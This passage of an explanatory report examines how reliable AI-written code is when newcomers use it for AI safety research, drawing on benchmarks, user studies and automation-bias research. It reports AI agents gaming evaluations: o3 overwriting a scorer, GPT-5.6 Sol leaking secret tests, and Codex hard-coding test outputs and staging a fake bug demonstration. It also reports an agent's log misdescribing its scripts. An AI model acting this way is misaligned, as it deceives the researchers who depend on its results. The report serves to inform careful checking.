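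The last row is the closest to what a coding assistant does for a newcomer, but it doesn't mean that 85% of AI-written research code is wrong. Many agents gave up early, and failed attempts used on average only 29% of the available computing time. A paper's description may also be too incomplete for anyone to rebuild the method. None of the four agents used the strongest models available in September 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had already scored 95% on CORE-Bench, but that benchmark mostly tests whether agents can rerun existing code.

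The most common mistake by agents in *RECLAIM*, made in 63 of the 400 runs, was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the published numbers. Salunkhe and colleagues could see that these runs had failed because they knew what numbers the code should have produced. A new experiment has no published numbers to compare against, so the same faulty code would produce what looks like a finding.

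Research code also leaves more to the programmer's judgement than most software does. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of research automation, notes that research code involves underspecified algorithms and design choices that nobody wrote down. It therefore warns that a high score on ordinary software benchmarks doesn't prove a model is ready to write research code.

### Honest mistakes and reward hacking

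Some incorrect code comes from reward hacking, in which the agent bypasses the task rather than trying to do it and failing. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's model o3 was asked to solve programming-contest problems. The model instead wrote a script that replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success, submitted a trivial program for each problem, and printed an accuracy of 100%.

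An honest mistake can produce the same figure. If a script accidentally loads the answer key in place of the model's replies, it will compare the key with itself and report 100% accuracy. The program runs without an error in both cases, and the researcher can't tell from the number which one happened.

An honest mistake can raise or lower a score, while reward hacking pushes it towards the result the agent was asked to achieve. An agent asked to measure how often a model lies has no particular number to aim for. But if it is asked for a training method that makes the model lie less, a hack will look like a successful safety measure. Telling the agent to keep going until the score improves may remove some honest mistakes, but it also gives the agent more chances to find a hack.

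In June 2026, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

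Cheating is much more common on long tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) found that at least 16% of successful runs were illegitimate on tasks that take a skilled human more than eight hours. Someone who accepted every pass on these tasks would have been wrong about roughly one in six. The true share may be higher, since METR can count only the cheating it detects.

Reward hacking rates vary widely with the task and the instructions. Across all of METR's HCAST tasks, o3 reward-hacked in only 0.7% of runs. But *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week project by a BlueDot course participant, found that o3 did so in all ten runs of a task about speeding up model training. Clearer instructions didn't help, but telling the model more about the situation cut the count to three in ten. The project's figures are rough because it used only ten runs per condition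 and another AI model as the judge.

Users also cannot assume that a more capable model will cheat less. UK AISI compared the kinds of cheating that different models attempted and concluded that how a developer trains a model matters substantially, as well as the model's ability.

### Longer programs hide more failures

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a program written by a coding agent can fall short of its specification while passing the tests the agent can see. Its 30 programming tasks range from a small tool for reading data files (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agents used models such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6.

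Each task came with a written specification and a set of visible tests that checked one feature at a time. Zhao and colleagues then ran hidden tests that combined the same features, as a real user would. The hidden tests added no new requirements, so a program that met the specification would pass both sets. The measure of failure is the gap:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

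Nearly all programs did well on the visible tests, but the gap grew with task length. For every tenfold increase in lines of code, the 90th-percentile gap (the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed) grew by about 27 percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. However, length explains only about a fifth of the variation, and some short tasks also had gaps.

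Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but most of it came from code that did parts of the job properly. One database program handled each type of query correctly by itself and passed every visible test. But it passed only 35% of the hidden tests, because its parts couldn't share information when a query combined them. Deliberate exploits were rare. In the most extreme one, Codex was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code. It instead stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table, and the resulting program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

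An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run discarded it because the fake one scored higher. A researcher who asks for several versions of an analysis and keeps the one with the best score could unknowingly make the same choice.

More thorough visible tests helped on some tasks but not on others. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task. Passing tests that the agent has seen is therefore weak evidence that its code is correct, even when there are many tests.

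### Compared with what a non-expert would write

Without AI-written code, a newcomer would usually have to write their own or not run the experiment. AI assistants do well compared with those alternatives. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

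METR says its human task times are for someone with little or no prior context on the project, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor. An engineer who had worked on the same code for years would be faster, but a biologist or policy analyst who has just begun to program would probably do worse than METR's testers. METR didn't test beginners, so this is an inference, though a strong one for tasks with a clear right answer. A beginner who writes an experiment by hand may well end up with more bugs than one who uses an assistant.

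The advantage is smaller where the work depends on judgement. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Many safety experiments depend on designing an evaluation and scoring open-ended text. A non-expert is therefore likely to get good code for a clearly described test, but can't count on the assistant to notice if the test itself is bad.

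### Why better assistants may not mean fewer errors per project

Projects can contain more errors even as AI tools make fewer errors per task, because people use better tools to attempt bigger projects. For example, if an assistant gets 5% of a program's components wrong, a newcomer's ten-component experiment will contain half an error on average, and the chance of at least one error is 40%, assuming errors are independent. If a better assistant gets only 1% wrong and the newcomer therefore attempts an experiment with 100 components, the average rises to one error and the chance of at least one rises to 63%.

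The size of a feasible project is growing quickly, as measured by METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model fails half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks by November 2026. Users who lengthen their tasks as fast as the horizon grows will see the same failure rate, and they will have to look for each failure in a much larger program.

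*SpecBench* supports both parts of this argument, since gaps were smaller for stronger models and larger for longer programs. Errors don't have to grow, however, because a newcomer who runs the same small experiment with each new model gets the full benefit of the lower error rate.

### Applying these figures to safety experiments

Some of these rates are probably too high for a newcomer's safety experiment. A short script that sends prompts to a model and averages the scores is smaller than anything in *SpecBench*, and a skilled programmer could write it in much less than the eight hours that METR's 16% is based on. It also uses common Python tools, which appear far more often in models' training data than quantum software does.

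Other differences suggest a higher rate. Experts wrote the prompts in the quantum study, and the agents in *SpecBench* had detailed specifications and tests. A newcomer may give the assistant two sentences and no tests. The newcomer also has no correct answer to compare with, so they can't tell which of the plausible numbers are wrong.

The quantum results allow a rough check of the formula given earlier, which assumed 20 places where an error would change the conclusion. Its invented values put the chance of a silent error at 2.5% per place (0.05 × 0.5). If GPT-5.2's programs also had 20 such places, with independent errors, its share of wrong numbers would imply a chance per place of about 1% on the magnet problem, 2% on the hydrogen molecule and more than 10% on the particle physics problem. That range is so wide that almost any plausible guess, including the invented 2.5%, would fall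 within it.

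## What controlled studies show about beginners who code with AI

The chance that an author misses a silent error (m in the earlier formula) depends on the author as well as the tool. Several research groups have compared people who code with and without an assistant, or watched beginners direct an assistant and read its code. Their participants worked on websites, encryption functions and course exercises, so the results apply only indirectly to safety experiments.

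### Less secure code and more confidence in it

The best-known early experiment concerned security. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, most of them undergraduates, short tasks in which a careless solution leaves a security hole. They randomly assigned 33 people to work with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 to work without it. Both groups could search the web. On four of the five tasks, the group with the assistant produced fewer secure solutions:

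| Task | Secure solutions with the assistant | Secure solutions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

The two groups showed no clear difference on the fifth task, formatting a number in C. Yet on every task, people with the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Those who trusted the assistant more tended to have less secure solutions. On the folder task, trust averaged 4.0 among assisted participants with insecure solutions and 1.5 among those with secure ones.

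For the folder task, one participant accepted a check written by Codex that tested whether a file's path began with the folder's name. The check works for ordinary paths, but a path can begin with the folder's name and then lead out of the folder. Like a silent bug in an experiment, this flaw lets the program run normally and pass the obvious tests.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The group without AI had only 14 people, so 43% of it is six people. When Perry and colleagues controlled for participants' backgrounds, the effect across all tasks narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056), and no single task showed a significant effect after correcting for multiple comparisons. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) describes an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people writing C with an assistant produced only 10% more security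 bugs than people without one. It also cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from about 37% to 27%.

### Beginners who misdirect the assistant or misread its code

Beginners have to get the assistant to write the program they want before they can check it. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) gave 120 students who had completed one programming course eight problems each, all at the level of that course. For each problem, students saw example inputs and outputs, described the program in words and had a model write it. Software then told them whether the code was correct, and they could revise the description if it wasn't. Even with this help, students eventually succeeded only 57% of the time on average, according to Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*.

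Zi and colleagues studied how well beginners read AI-written code. They gave 32 students, who had also completed one course, five short functions written by Code Llama, an open-weight model. For each function, students first read a description of the task and predicted what the function should return for three inputs. They then read the code and predicted what it actually returned. Students got all three predictions right for 59% of the descriptions but only 32.5% of the functions.

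Half of the functions contained bugs, and students did significantly worse on those. Of the 32 students, 29 predicted the output that the description called for at least once when the code would have returned something else. The researchers had reminded students that the code might be wrong. They attribute the mistake to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. Someone who reads code this way can mistake a faulty script for the experiment they meant to run. But beginners can also run code to see what it returns, so the 32.5% probably understates what they could find out in practice.

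In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) watched 21 beginners write a C++ program that reports whether a list contains more positive or more negative numbers. The students could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types. All but one student finished within 35 minutes, but about half struggled. One misread the task and started counting even and odd numbers, and Copilot supplied nearly all the code for this wrong problem. When the student asked ChatGPT why the results were incorrect, it pointed to variables that had no starting value. The student noticed the real mistake only after the course's marking software rejected the program.

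Struggling students often finished with what Prather and colleagues call an "illusion of competence". One student said ChatGPT had helped validate their own problem-solving, when they had actually used it to get a solution.

None of these three studies had a group without AI, so they can't show that assistants make beginners worse. Prather and colleagues did repeat an earlier study of students without AI, this time with students who had it. They saw all five difficulties the earlier study had identified and three new ones, including students being misled by a suggestion.

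### Better code but weaker understanding

Randomised trials can separate the effect of the assistant from the inexperience of the user. Shen and Tamkin ran one with support from Anthropic, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. More than half of the programmers had at least seven years of coding experience. Half of the participants could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions.

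Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The group that had used the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The difference was about three quarters of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.74). The assistant did not make people significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, though Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison. They think the group without AI got better at debugging because it ran into more errors and had to fix them unaided.

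How people used the assistant may matter as much as whether they had one. Two participants had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood the result, much as Dower advises sprint participants to do. They averaged 86% on the quiz. Four others repeatedly asked the assistant to debug or verify their code. They averaged 24%, the lowest score for any pattern of use, and took the longest. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the first two may have been stronger programmers. Still, the results suggest that people learn more when they ask the assistant to explain code than when they rely on it to debug or check their work.

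In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students, who had 5.4 years of coding experience on average, to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. One group had an agent that edited the files directly. The other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so its users still had to write most of the code. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

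The agent users' programs met more of the requirements, but the agent users scored lower on questions about their own code. Both differences were large (d above 0.8). When the students then had to add features to their programs without the agent, the two groups did about equally well, even though the agent users had better code to build on.

Among students who used a chatbot, those who knew more about web programming wrote better first programs. When students used an agent, novices' programs were as accurate as experts', but the novices still understood them less well. So a working program is no longer good evidence that its author could find a fault in it.

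Agent users copied the task's requirements in 79% of their prompts. The few who accepted edits one file at a time scored 78% on the comprehension questions, while those who accepted edits automatically scored 62%. The first group also tended to know more beforehand, so reviewing edits may not have caused the whole difference.

### How many planted errors people find

Those two trials measured understanding, but *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured whether people find bugs. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program by hand and another with a chat assistant running Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, without knowing that a test would follow. The experimenters then planted four errors in each program, such as a reversed condition or a number that was off by one, and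 five in a third program that the participant had never seen.

| Code | Planted errors found | Average time per error | Share of marked errors that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 37 seconds | 2.4% |
| Written with the assistant | 80% | 60 seconds | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 109 seconds | 12.7% |

Participants missed about 12% of the errors in their own code, 20% in code they had written with AI and 33% in unfamiliar code. These rates are the closest available measurements of m. If the other invented values in the earlier formula stay the same, the chance that at least one error that changes the conclusion remains is about 4%, 8% and 12% respectively.

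All three miss rates probably understate the share of errors a newcomer would miss in their own experiment. The participants knew that the code contained errors, each program was short, and they had seen working versions of two of the three programs. A script that an agent wrote and the experimenter has never read is more like the unfamiliar program than the one written with the chat assistant. Each extra point on a five-point scale of self-rated coding proficiency was associated with about 37% less time per error. More years of professional experience were not associated with the same advantage.

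### Knowing less without checking more

People can badly misjudge how AI affects their work. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR announced changes to the experiment's design in February 2026, and Balepur and colleagues note that it has acknowledged selection bias. For example, if developers avoid tasks they might have to do without AI, the trial leaves out the work where AI helps most. The slowdown may therefore not apply to current tools, but the gap between measured and perceived speed is still a reason not to rely on people's impressions.

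People seem to judge how well they understand their code more accurately than they judge whether it works. Balepur and colleagues found that agent users rated their understanding lower than chatbot users did, and that these ratings tracked measured understanding. In the study by Oertel and colleagues, people who said they understood their code better also found errors faster, although 18 of 33 reported no difference between code they wrote by hand and code they wrote with AI. These results are consistent with the overconfidence that Perry and colleagues found, because people can know they don't understand a program and still believe it works.

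Weaker understanding did not lead people to check more, either. In Oertel and colleagues' study, the assistant saved participants about ten minutes of programming, but screen recordings showed no obvious increase in checking. One participant described their approach as "tests pass, zap, done." Beginners may also doubt the value of their own checks. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026), a survey of researchers who code, found that less experienced respondents trusted the AI more than they trusted themselves.

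### The missing trial of research validity

No published trial appears to have given some non-experts an AI assistant, withheld it from others, and measured whether their research conclusions were correct. Even trials of beginners using coding agents are scarce. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) analysed how closely 36 people watched an agent over repeated tasks, but only six of them were beginners.

In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) observed three teams of four AI researchers, who had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper with tools such as Claude Code. Two of the teams said they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting". Observers logged 33 uses of AI and recorded no decision about the output in 27 of them, though they may have been too busy to note it. The participants weren't beginners, and the exercise can't show whether AI made the research less valid, because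 every team had AI and nobody scored the papers.

Shen and Tamkin mention a study by Wiles and colleagues whose participants were closer to the people this report is about. Wiles and colleagues gave non-technical consultants AI for data science tasks, and the consultants' new abilities disappeared when they lost access to it. That result doesn't show whether the analyses they produced with AI were right.

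Experiments on checking published research suggest that a validity trial is feasible. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) includes a randomised study in which five experienced evaluators reproduced results from 20 papers, with and without an agent. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes a larger exercise that compared human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams. A trial for newcomers could give participants a research question whose answer the organisers already know and count how many reach it. The hardest part might be keeping the control group from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots, about a quarter to a third of that group used it anyway.

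### From security flaws and coursework to research

The share of insecure programs in Perry and colleagues' experiment can't be used to estimate the share of false findings, because programmers would find security flaws and invalidating bugs in different ways. Both leave a program running, but a security flaw usually leaves the normal output unchanged, so the programmer has to know what kind of attack to look for. A bug that invalidates an experiment changes its result, so even someone who can't read the code can discover it by testing a case with a known answer.

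Beginners look more successful in coursework than they would be in research, because they usually find out when their program is wrong. Prather and colleagues' students had marking software, and Balepur and colleagues' students could see their game misbehave on the screen. Oertel and colleagues gave participants an example of a failed test whenever their code was incorrect. A newcomer running an original experiment has none of these checks, so a completion rate like 20 out of 21 is a poor predictor of how many would get a valid result.

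Some of these findings are probably out of date because models have improved. Codex's security record and the 57% success rate in Nguyen and colleagues' study both come from models that wrote much worse code than current ones and were probably worse at interpreting vague requests. The finding that people lose understanding will probably hold for longer, because the loss depends mainly on how much of the work they do themselves. It appeared with three different models, among both students and experienced programmers. Two of those trials used chat assistants, and today's agents leave users even less to do.

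But weaker understanding doesn't necessarily lead to more false results. If a better model makes a fifth as many errors and its user misses twice as large a share of them, two fifths as many errors go unnoticed. Balepur and colleagues' follow-up task reflected both effects, which roughly cancelled out.

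## How researchers check AI-written code, and why the checks fail

Researchers doing original work have no software to grade their code, so they have to devise their own checks. In a survey in July and August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues asked researchers who write code to describe a recent task they had done with an AI tool and how they had decided the output was acceptable.

The survey produced 506 usable accounts, nearly all from the United States and mostly from universities. Student research assistants were the largest group (40.5%). Respondents had programmed for a median of six years, but only 8.7% worked in computer and information sciences. They are more like biologists moving into AI safety than complete beginners.

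### What researchers say they check

Most of the checks were quick and informal. An account could mention more than one.

| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Run the code | 52.8% |
| Look at the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Look at a chart | 16.2% |
| Rely on intuition or knowledge of the field | 11.1% |
| Consult documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compare with a known or earlier result | 7.5% |
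| Use automated tests | 2.8% |
| Ask the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| Ask a colleague | 2.0% |
| Work out the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |

In about half of the accounts (49.2%), respondents mentioned only one check. In 31 of the 88 accounts about debugging, they mentioned only running the code. One respondent said, "the more complicated it gets, the less I read it."

The figures depend on what people chose to mention, so some may have left out checks and others may have exaggerated how carefully they check. Even so, 28.7% of respondents said they regularly use unit tests, which automatically check one small piece of a program, but only 2.8% mentioned any automated test of the AI's code.

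Checking methods varied little with experience. People who read the code, for example, did not have significantly more years of programming experience than people who didn't, and veterans reported no more checks than newcomers. Newcomers may still get less out of the same check, because an experienced researcher looking at a table knows which numbers should add up. O'Brien and colleagues suggest teaching what senior researchers look for in a program's output.

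The survey covers an earlier generation of tools. ChatGPT was the main tool for 61.7% of respondents, and only 1.4% named Claude Code. The most common check in the survey adds almost nothing when an agent has already fixed the crashes. O'Brien and colleagues expect researchers to spend less time devising checks and more time judging whether the agent's own checks are good enough. Judging those checks may be harder for a newcomer.

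### Confidence without better checks

Respondents also rated their confidence, from 1 to 5, in doing the task without AI, in the tool, and in their own judgement of its output. Those with less than about four years of programming experience tended to rate the tool above themselves, while those with more tended to do the reverse.

People's confidence in their evaluation of the code had no clear relationship to how they had evaluated it. Its correlation with the number of checks was 0.05. It correlated more strongly with their confidence in the tool (0.33) and in doing the task alone (0.30).

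The short written accounts may be too crude to reveal a link that exists, since someone who wrote "I ran it" may also have compared the numbers with something. Alternatively, trust in the tool may partly take the place of checking. O'Brien and colleagues can't rule out either explanation. If trust does replace some checking, Dower's advice to keep questioning the assistant until you are confident has a drawback, because the people who trust the assistant most will stop asking first.

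### Why "it runs and looks right" is weak evidence

Running the code can't reveal a silent bug, and looking at the output reveals one only if the researcher wouldn't accept the result as right. Researchers run experiments because they don't know the answer, so they would accept a wide range of results. In the earlier example, a scorer counted 60 empty replies as refusals and reported a refusal rate of 65% instead of 50%. Either figure would look reasonable to someone who had never measured that model.

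The strength of a check depends on how much more often correct code passes it than faulty code does. Suppose 25% of scripts contain an invalidating silent bug. Suppose also that the results look right for 95% of the correct scripts and 80% of the faulty ones. These numbers are invented. For a script whose results look right, the chance of a bug is then

(0.25 × 0.80) / (0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.95) ≈ 0.22

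The inspection reduced the risk that the script is faulty only from 25% to 22%. A check that catches 90% of faulty scripts would have reduced it to about 3%.

One respondent in the survey said a figure was "literally visually validated". Looking at a figure is enough to check details such as the colour of a line, but not to check the numbers plotted. Much of the code in a safety experiment filters, merges and counts a model's replies. O'Brien and colleagues point out that in this kind of data handling the output often doesn't show whether it is correct, so the fact that the code ran is little evidence that the results are right.

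They therefore distinguish checks that rely only on the exchange between the person and the AI from checks that use outside evidence. Running the code, looking at a chart and asking the same AI for an explanation are checks of the first kind. A hand calculation, a separate program or another person's review provides evidence that the assistant didn't produce. A few respondents got such evidence with little effort. One made two small data files whose answer was easy to work out and ran the code on them.

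Evidence that an agent produces for its own work can look independent when it isn't. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, Luu describes asking Codex which change to a program had introduced a bug. After several answers that couldn't be right, Codex named a plausible change and said that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video and got a convincing one that showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. But when Luu repeated the steps by hand, he found that Codex had staged the failure in an artificial browser environment.

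### Automation bias

Researchers studied automation bias in aviation long before chatbots existed. Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*'s discussion of medical AI, argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they already have.

In its review of earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) defines two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, a researcher makes an error of commission if they ask the assistant about some empty replies and accept its incorrect answer that these are refusals. They make an error of omission if the assistant never mentions the empty replies and they never look for any. Silent bugs are especially likely to lead to errors of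 omission, because nothing prompts the researcher to ask about them.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed over-reliance to how people divide their attention, and found that people skip independent checks most when their minds are busy. A sprint participant finishing the write-up in hour 28 of 30 is in that position.

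A usually reliable assistant makes the problem worse, because checking its code seldom turns up an error. If it gets 19 of 20 components right, someone who inspects all of them will find nothing wrong 19 times. Skipping the checks to do other work can seem sensible, and often is, but if the faulty component is the scorer, the experiment's results may be wrong.

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were always right for the first ten mammograms, which built up trust, and then wrong for 12 of the other 40. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

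| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so inexperience mattered mainly when they were wrong. For the same reason, a newcomer's project may look as good as an expert's. People also tend to trust coding assistants early, because a project usually begins with steps that are easy to check, such as loading a file or drawing a chart. The percentages don't apply directly to code, because the experimenters invented the suggestions and made 30% of the later ones wrong.

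### How far expertise and training help

Expertise helped the radiologists a good deal, but even the very experienced group's accuracy fell 37 points when the advice was wrong. Attention explains this, because knowing what a mistake looks like helps only if the reader is checking for mistakes.

More recent studies involving language models have found similar results. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents assessed written breast-imaging cases alongside risk estimates from a language model. Residents further along in their training had far lower odds of automation bias (an odds ratio of 0.09), but with only 20 people, the size of that effect is very uncertain.

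Training people to use AI may not be enough either. In a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, worked through six invented cases. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions. The other received suggestions into which the experimenters had inserted serious errors, and it did significantly worse. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the harm, but the training clearly didn't eliminate it.

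The effort of checking also affects how often people correct AI errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to verify. Someone who can't read code would find checking it harder than almost anyone in these studies found checking AI output.

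### Evidence that people resist AI advice

Some studies find little automation bias, or find that people rely on automation too little. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks similar to their own work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent.

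In a trial of a chatbot that helps patients move from primary care to a specialist, researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. According to *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. In an identification task, participants gave an answer, saw advice from an AI and could then change their answer. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. However, the study measured only errors of commission. Its participants had also answered before the AI contradicted them, whereas someone who asks an assistant to write a scorer usually has no answer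 of their own.

A newcomer to AI safety falls between the groups in these studies. Unlike an online worker paid by the task, the newcomer cares about the result, but lacks the knowledge available to the experts who resisted bad advice. For someone who is motivated and has time to check, the risk is therefore probably lower than the radiology figures suggest, though no study has measured it for experiments like these.

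### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One of the better-supported ways to reduce over-reliance on AI is to ask people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which this worked, and O'Brien and colleagues note that such methods take more effort. Explanations are less dependable because they can increase over-reliance, and they help mainly when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Checking 600 lines of unfamiliar code isn't easy in that sense, even with a clear explanation.

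Another approach is to have the AI withhold its advice when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) tested this with clinicians. A false negative means missing something that is there. If coding assistants had the same effect, researchers would follow wrong advice less often but miss more bugs.

Before seeing the assistant's code, a non-expert can write down what the output should look like, even if they couldn't write the code themselves. For the refusal experiment, they might write that each arm should have 200 replies, none should be empty, and harmless requests should almost never be refused. The empty replies would have violated the second expectation. A non-expert can state these expectations without knowing the results because they concern whether the experiment worked.

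Predicting the finding itself is riskier. A researcher who writes down that the instruction will raise refusals by about 15 points, and then measures a 15-point rise, has less reason to look for errors, even if a bug produced the match.

### Why surviving bugs favour the hoped-for result

Researchers tend to investigate results that surprise or disappoint them and accept results they expected. In the survey, for example, one respondent looked up how a plotting function worked because the results were "slightly different than what I expected", and another described checking whether results "look reasonable and match what I expect". O'Brien and colleagues also cite an observational study of 22 professional analysts, who first checked what the AI had done and then, once something looked off, checked whether the results made sense.

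This uneven scrutiny affects which errors survive. The earlier formula assumed that authors miss 60% of silent errors. Suppose instead that they miss 90% of the errors that produce a welcome result, because they go straight to the write-up, and 30% of those that produce an unwelcome one, because they debug the code. If errors are equally likely to produce either kind of result, the average is still 60%, but three quarters of the surviving errors (0.9 out of 1.2) favour the result the author hoped for, even if every author is honest.

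Repeated debugging also makes a false success more likely. Suppose a safety measure does nothing, but each version of the script has a 10% chance of containing a bug that makes the measure look effective. An author who asks the assistant to "find out what's wrong" after every disappointing result, and stops at the first good one, has a 41% chance of a false success within five versions (1 − 0.9⁵), if the bugs arise independently. Few people would have written five versions when each took a day of programming, but an agent can write them in an afternoon.

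Agents may also favor the results the author hopes for. One bioinformatics researcher complains that language models tend to choose tests that are likely to come out well and to interpret the results in whatever way the user seems to want. That is a personal impression, but it fits the sycophancy that experiments like Wang's are meant to measure.

Published research contains errors that fit this pattern, though individual cases can't prove it. *The Effect of High-Tech Statistical Analysis on the P-values of Top Researchers* covers Michael Wiebe's recheck of a 2021 economics paper by Moretti, which linked the size of high-tech clusters to patenting. Wiebe found a coding error in one analysis and the wrong statistical model in another. With both fixed, the effect disappeared. In the study of classifier alarms, the unfair comparison also favoured the new method. But critics have more reason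 to recheck a striking positive result than a negative one, so errors in the other direction may go unreported.

In AI safety, the result a researcher hopes for depends on the project. Someone testing a countermeasure hopes that it works, so the bugs that survive checking will tend to make models look safer than they are. Someone looking for deception or sabotage may hope to find it, because a model that behaves well makes for a less interesting post, so the surviving bugs will tend to make models look more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues suspect that broken safety tests make models look safe by default. Their suspicion is about which bugs arise, but researchers' hopes affect which bugs get fixed, and can therefore strengthen or reverse that tendency in the published results.

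Authors can more easily give welcome and unwelcome results the same checks if they choose those checks before running the experiment, when neither they nor the AI assistant knows the result.

### A project its author could not judge

In 2026 a forum user with three to five free hours a week tested whether Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, could do interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of models. The project was about "soft prompts", strings of numbers that steer a model as a written prompt would but don't correspond to any words. The user wanted to know whether a soft prompt could be broken down into a weighted mixture of ordinary, readable prompts.

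The user took several sensible precautions. They posted the plan beforehand, along with a prediction that Claude would most likely show the idea to be bad. They planned to start by testing the method on an ordinary prompt whose breakdown was already known, and they specified a result that would end the project early.

Claude then worked for about 36 hours, with the user present for only a couple of them. Inefficient training code took up most of that time. The session produced a huge amount of output, but when the user started writing it up, they couldn't be confident in any of it. Claude had left out obvious follow-up experiments without saying so, and the scripts the user spot-checked sometimes had little connection to their descriptions in Claude's solid-looking research log.

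The user recognised no mistakes in most of what they inspected. They knew enough to find parts of the code suspicious, but not enough to trust themselves to catch every error. They concluded that Claude could not do research of reasonable quality under their supervision, because they lacked the skills to evaluate its output. They left open whether it could with a more expert supervisor or better supporting software.

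The project may not have contained an invalidating bug, and its results could be largely right, but the author had no good way of knowing. The early precautions didn't solve this, because testing the basic method doesn't show that all the code an agent writes afterwards is correct. The author avoided publishing a doubtful finding as a firm one by opening some of the scripts and comparing them with the log. Another user with the same output could have read only the log and written a confident post.

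### An error that a collaborator noticed

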